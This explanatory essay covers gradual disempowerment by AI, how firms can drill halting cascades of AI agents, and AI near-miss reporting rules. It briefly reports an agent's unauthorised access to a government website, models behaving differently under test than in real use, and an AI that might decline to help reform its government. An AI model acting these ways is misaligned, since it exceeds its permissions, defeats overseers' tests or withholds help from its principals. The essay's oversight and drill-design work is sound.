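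They expect many people to miss the change because life may improve while it happens. Crime could fall and incomes rise as people lose their say over where the economy is going. Attempts to protect people can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, nobody starves, but citizens depend for their living on a government that no longer needs them.

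Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies can spend their growing wealth on influencing laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades, which could make it harder for people to notice the problem and organise. They suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue, but call such limits stopgaps. Companies will try harder to get round a rule the more money it costs them, and countries that adopt it may fall behind those that do not. They think nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

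*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a useful standard for calling disempowerment permanent. People must have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it. The second condition, which is equivalent to a point of no return, is much harder to meet, because people who have stopped using their influence could still recover it if they control the courts, the army or the electricity supply.

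### What the critics say

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes only feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose jobs or status usually fight back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers did the same in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. The workers AI displaces are often skilled professionals, who may organise better than the machine-breakers did. Europe, China and the United States also regulate AI very differently, which makes a uniform worldwide slide less likely.

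This is a gap in the theory, but resistance does not always succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He also expects companies and employees who depend on AI for their living to form a bloc that defends it, so political conflict could speed up the process as well as stop it. Kulveit and colleagues do mention revolt, and argue that AI surveillance and automated forces could make it much harder. Nobody knows whether political conflict would do more to stop the process or to speed it up.

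Other critics doubt that people would give up power if their AI systems were aligned. The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that the scenario is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It asks why people could not deal with the problems as they emerge, and adds that handing decisions to aligned AI might be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent. In a related online discussion, one commenter argued that shareholders and board members want to keep their power and would vote to do so without needing to coordinate.

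One of the paper's authors replied that companies and governments, not individuals, build and own most AI systems, and that a system that faithfully serves a company may not serve people in general. Another reply was to ask who would consult the helpful AI and act on its answer. If the remedy were a drastic reform of the government, an AI supervised by that government might decline to help.

The argument about shareholders is a fairly strong reason to doubt that everyone would lose power, but it gives little reason to think that people who own no shares would keep theirs. If it is right, the more likely danger is that a small group keeps control of the automated economy. That would be very bad for everyone else, but someone could still order a halt.

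### How governments saved the ozone layer

The best historical case for the sceptic began in 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. No one could see or feel this happening, and the industry disputed it for years. The response went through the same stages as a halt in an emergency, only over decades:

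| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their warning |
| 1978 | The United States bans CFCs in most spray cans |
| May 1985 | British scientists report that spring ozone over their Antarctic station has fallen by about a third |
| September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol, which requires industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s |
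| March 1988 | DuPont, the largest producer, says it will stop making CFCs |
| 1990 | Governments agree on a complete phase-out and a fund to help poorer countries |
| 1996 | Industrial countries end nearly all production |
| 2010 | The deadline for developing countries passes |

Industrial countries ended nearly all CFC production 22 years after the first warning. The harm will last much longer, because CFCs stay in the air for decades. A scientific assessment for the United Nations, released in January 2023, projected that ozone over Antarctica would return to its 1980 level around 2066. The halt still came in time, and governments signed the treaty before scientists had firmly established what was causing the Antarctic losses.

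Noticing the ozone loss was partly luck. A NASA satellite had also recorded the very low values over Antarctica, but its software flagged them as suspect. The British team found the loss with a simple ground instrument it had kept running since the 1950s.

### Why some slow harms continue

Ozone was an unusually favourable case. Comparing it with cigarettes and carbon dioxide suggests what helped:

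| Slow harm | Agreed measurement | Substitute | Who had to change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Ozone and CFC levels in the air | Available for most uses within a few years | A small number of chemical companies | Production almost ended |
| Cigarettes | Death rates of smokers, from the 1950s | None that most smokers liked as much | A few companies and their many customers | US adult smoking fell from 42% in 1965 to about 12% in 2022 |
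| Carbon dioxide | Levels in the air, since 1958 | Expensive for decades | Nearly every firm and household | Yearly emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since 1990 |

Three cases cannot prove a rule, but CFCs, tobacco and carbon dioxide suggest that a substitute the responsible companies can profit from makes a large difference. DuPont resisted regulation at first, but it could hope to sell the replacements for CFCs, whereas the tobacco companies had nothing comparable. Agreed measurement was not enough, since people have measured carbon dioxide well for longer than they have worried about CFCs. Having only a few companies to regulate was not enough either, since the tobacco companies were few but rich, and they used their money to delay regulation.

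Gradual disempowerment is harder to measure. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output, the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of new laws. But they admit that there is no outside standard for judging how well a society serves its people, so someone who learned that AI makes 40 per cent of corporate decisions would not know whether that was too many.

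People are the obvious substitute for AI agents, but they will be harder to bring back if they have lost the skills. Responsibility is only partly concentrated. A few companies make the leading models, much as a few companies made CFCs, but anyone can run an openly released model, and millions of firms use AI.

Growing dependence can also end the period in which a halt is worthwhile. In the earlier invented example, a halt cost $1 billion and a disaster would cost $50 billion. Suppose people put the chance of disaster at 1 per cent today and raise their estimate by one percentage point a year as evidence comes in. If dependence makes the halt 20 per cent more expensive each year, it is worth its cost only between two and eight years from now. If the cost grows by 30 per cent a year, the halt is never worth it, even though people grow more worried every year. Cheaper partial measures would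 extend this period, which is a good reason to start them early.

Governments can also make sure that the parties they are checking don't control all the measurements. In 2018 scientists reported that air samples showed emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, although countries' official figures showed almost no production. Researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. By the end of Christiano's story, people have no independent measurements like these left.

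Narrower harms are easier to track than a general loss of influence. In the slow medicines example, a health ministry could send people to count how many patients live more than ten miles from a pharmacy. It could also start paying rural pharmacies to stay open well before wholesalers forgot how to supply them. It could do both without identifying which agent was responsible or switching any agents off.

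## How to test a halt before it is needed

A firm can find out whether it would halt a cascade in time by staging a fake one and timing its response. The test needs to cover the whole response, not only the switch, because most of OpenAI's delay in September 2026 came before the order to stop. The firm can then compare its total time to halt with the time it would have before the point of no return.

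### The procedure

A medicines wholesaler whose AI agents accept customers' orders could run such a test in seven steps:

1. **Choose a cascade and a deadline.** One plausible cascade starts with a false report of a shortage, after which customers' agents rush to order. The wholesaler cannot observe society's point of no return, so it picks an earlier event that it can observe, such as the departure of the lorries carrying its last insulin.
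2. **Set the trigger.** The wholesaler writes down in advance which reading should lead to a halt and who may order one. Otherwise staff can decide afterwards that whatever they did was right.
3. **Start without warning the staff.** Only a few controllers know about the exercise. They send the agents fake orders, make sure nobody loads a real lorry because of them, and end the exercise if a real emergency comes up. Some tests should take place on holidays, since Citigroup's faulty order in 2022 came while the usual desk's staff were on leave.
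4. **Time each stage.** Controllers record when staff notice the problem, understand it, decide and act. The total alone would not show which stage to shorten.
5. **Count what is still moving.** Controllers count the agents still acting and the actions in flight, such as orders that an agent has accepted but the warehouse has not yet sent. They should use the warehouse's records, because an agent that nobody connected to the switch may also be missing from the switch's own list.
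6. **Run the fallback for a full working period.** Staff do the agents' work by hand for a whole shift, using a copy of a normal day's orders so that real customers do not suffer.
7. **Restart.** Controllers turn the agents back on a few at a time and watch whether orders surge again.

Staff may mistake an unannounced test for a real emergency and act on it outside the firm. On 13 January 2018, a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency management agency started a missile drill without notice. One employee took it for a real attack and sent a warning to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones, partly because nobody had prepared a message for a false alarm. The people running an unannounced test therefore need a way to block anything staff might send outside the firm.

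### An invented test record

All the figures in this example are invented. The wholesaler has 60 agents, and its deadline is 13:00, when the lorries would leave.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | Controllers start sending fake orders |
| 9:25 | Orders reach twice their usual level, and the alarm sounds |
| 9:40 | The duty manager works out that customers' agents are reacting to a false report |
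| 9:50 | The duty manager asks for permission to stop the agents |
| 12:10 | The operations director lands after a flight and gives permission |
| 12:12 | The switch stops all 57 agents that it controls. Three agents run by a supplier carry on, and 420 orders are in flight |
| 12:40 | The supplier stops the other three |
| 13:00 | The deadline passes |
| 13:35 | Staff cancel the last unwanted order |

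The halt came 35 minutes too late because staff waited 140 minutes for permission. The switch itself took two minutes, so a faster one could have saved no more than that. If a deputy had been able to approve the halt within 15 minutes, staff would have cancelled the last order by about 11:30, an hour and a half before the deadline.

The fallback failed too. Copies of normal orders arrived at 500 an hour for eight hours. Staff handled 480 in the first hour but only 310 in the last, because their printed stock list had gone out of date. At the end of the shift, 840 orders were waiting. A one-hour test would have ended with a backlog of 20 and looked like a success. When controllers restarted the first ten agents, they treated the backlog as new demand, and the alarm sounded again 12 minutes later.

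In October 2026 the FCA said it expected financial firms to stress-test their AI systems and maintain fallback options, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). The invented wholesaler could have done both and still missed these problems if it had tested only the switch and run the fallback for only an hour.

### What existing exercises cover

Supervisors already run exercises that involve many firms, but none of the main ones appears to include AI agents that react to one another.

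The Bank of England's system-wide exploratory scenario has the most suitable method for testing a halt. The Bank asked banks, insurers and funds what they would do in a shock, and then how they would respond once they learned what the others had done. An ordinary stress test measures whether each bank would survive. A&O Shearman's *Bank of England System-Wide Exploratory Scenario Exercise* explains that the exercise focused on whether important British markets would keep working.

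The results, which the Bank published in November 2024, showed that funds wanted to borrow more from banks during the simulated stress than the banks were willing to lend. Each fund's plan might have looked sound in a test of that fund alone. A wholesaler and its customers could discover a similar mismatch if each was counting on the other's staff to sort out the orders. According to Oakes, in *Operational resilience in a rapidly changing world*, the Bank has since started another round, but it covers private markets, meaning investment and lending outside public exchanges.

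The Bank tests failures of computers and services separately. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes a voluntary programme with a different scenario each time:

- In 2022, firms modelled corrupted data in a retail payments scheme. The Bank concluded that they should plan to limit the harm, for example by giving customers credit, as well as finding another way to send the payments.
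- In 2024, firms modelled disruption to wholesale financial services. They needed a better understanding of what disconnecting from shared infrastructure involves, so that they could keep connections open where the risk allowed it.
- The 2026 test is about the failure of a cloud provider, and the Bank plans to publish its findings in summer 2027.

The finding about disconnection matters most for a halt, because a firm that cuts every link to stop its agents may also cut links that its fallback needs. Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025) adds that some wholesale payments are so complex and specialised that firms may have no substitute for them. Participants in the 2024 test supplied data and discussed their responses in workshops, which can expose a bad plan but cannot show how long a tired manager would take to find the right switch.

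AI will enter the programme in 2027. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the next scenario will involve advanced AI models, and that authorities planned a December 2026 exercise on simultaneous incidents involving such models. The scenario and the exercise both seem to cover AI mainly as a source of cyberattacks and disruption. But the Bank of England wrote in its November *Financial Stability Report* that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control "multi-agent dynamics". Project Logos may eventually help with that problem, but it is a research simulation and does not test firms' own halts.

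The Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center, part of the body that sets reliability standards for North America's grid, has run an electricity industry exercise called GridEx every two years since 2011. About 15,000 people from some 250 organisations took part in November 2023. Over two days, utility staff respond to simulated cyberattacks and physical attacks without disconnecting any real power lines, while senior executives and officials discuss a severe scenario separately.

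Reports on past GridEx exercises have recommended closer coordination with gas suppliers and telephone companies. Broken telephone links slowed the recovery from the 2025 Iberian blackout, which suggests that this was good advice. The published scenarios up to 2023 involved threats from human attackers rather than from AI agents reacting to one another.

A supervisor could combine these methods by connecting copies of several firms' agents in a simulated market and starting a false rumour. The firms' staff would themselves have to halt some of the agents, under time pressure. Firms may be reluctant to hand over copies of their agents, but they could run the copies on their own computers and share only the orders the agents place.

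### What a drill can miss

A drill is a poor test of whether people will accept the cost of stopping. A director may approve a fake halt within a minute because it costs almost nothing, but hesitate for an hour over a real one that would cost $1 billion. Running a drill unannounced helps only until staff suspect an exercise, which they will do more readily if the firm tests often.

AI agents may also behave differently in drills. In June, Breeden mentioned evidence that some models act differently in testing than in real use. If an agent can recognise fake orders, stopping in ten drills is weak evidence that it would stop in an emergency. Controllers can make fake orders harder to recognise by copying real orders from a busy day and changing only a few of them.

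Some firms test failures on live systems. In 2011 Netflix described a program called Chaos Monkey, which switches off some of its working servers at random so that engineers have to build a service that can cope. Netflix can do this because other servers take over the work. A hospital group that switched off all its purchasing agents would have no spare agents to take over. It could stop the agents for one hospital or one type of drug at a time, but those tests would miss problems that arise only when all the agents stop.

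An exercise can also include only the connections its planners know about. If nobody realises that the warehouse's telephones depend on the same cloud provider as the agents, the telephones will keep working during the exercise but may fail in a real outage.

A successful test at one firm is weak evidence about what would happen if many firms stopped their agents together. Suppose eight hospital groups separately test a fallback in which staff phone in 40 orders an hour to the same wholesaler, whose clerks can take 60. Every test succeeds. If all eight groups stopped their agents on the same day, the wholesaler would get 320 calls an hour, and its clerks could answer fewer than one in five.

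Even for one firm, a few successful drills prove little. A halt that fails a quarter of the time has a 42 per cent chance of passing three independent tests (0.75³), and about a 6 per cent chance of passing ten. A failed drill is much more useful, provided the firm then fixes the fault. British regulators use the CBEST programme to test financial firms with simulated cyberattacks. In *Bank of England on cyber defences*, Rowe quotes the consultant Carl Hunt as saying that 13 of these tests found 469 tactics that worked, and that many of the underlying problems had lasted for years.

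### Learning from near misses

Near misses can reveal some of what drills leave out, because the causes are real and nobody knows how the event will end. On 28 October 2018, the day before the Lion Air 737 MAX crashed, another crew flew the same aircraft and encountered the same fault. They regained control by switching off the motor that the software was using to push the nose down, and landed safely. Indonesian investigators found that the crew did not mention this step in their report to the engineers, and the aircraft took off again the next morning.

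Reports of near misses among AI agents could show how often cascades begin, what sets them off and how much time remained when a halt took effect. A yearly rise in near misses would warn supervisors before a halt first came too late. Supervisors could also match reports from different firms, such as a pharmacy chain's report of unusual orders and a bank's report of frozen accounts.

On 19 October 2026 the FCA said its rules on reporting major incidents would extend to significant AI failures and near misses. Legal 500 quotes Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, as saying such reporting for AI agents "is becoming a national security priority".

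That would be a considerable change from the incident-reporting rules the FCA had already finalised, which take effect on 18 March 2027. Those rules cover cascading failures, according to TLT's *FCA and PRA publish final rules on operational incident reporting*, but not near misses. *Operational incident and third party reporting incidents*, a guide to the rules, defines near misses as incidents that were thwarted, or contained before they reached a reporting threshold. A cascade halted early would fit this definition. The FCA would therefore receive reports of halts that came too late but few reports of halts that worked, and could not calculate how often halts succeed. Morgan Lewis' *Looking ahead UK FCA new operational incident and third party reporting rules* (2026) notes that firms may have to report some near misses under other duties.

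The British government is considering a wider reporting duty. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced plans to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including measures on reporting serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, objected that the announcement contained no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. Polo told ITPro, for *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, that a reporting duty might apply only to operators of essential services.

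A case in Australia suggests that omitting the developers would leave a serious gap. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government website holding health statistics. OpenAI did not notify the Australian authorities until September, according to UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026). In November the Australian government published recommendations that included mandatory reporting of dangerous AI behaviour.

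Even when the law requires it, firms may hesitate to report mistakes to a regulator that can fine them, and they cannot report a near miss that nobody noticed. American aviation has reduced the reluctance to report. Since 1976 pilots and air traffic controllers have sent confidential reports to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally does not punish people for unintentional mistakes that they promptly report to NASA. A similar scheme for AI agents would have to match reports from different firms before removing the firms' names, or nobody could tell that two small incidents belonged to one cascade.
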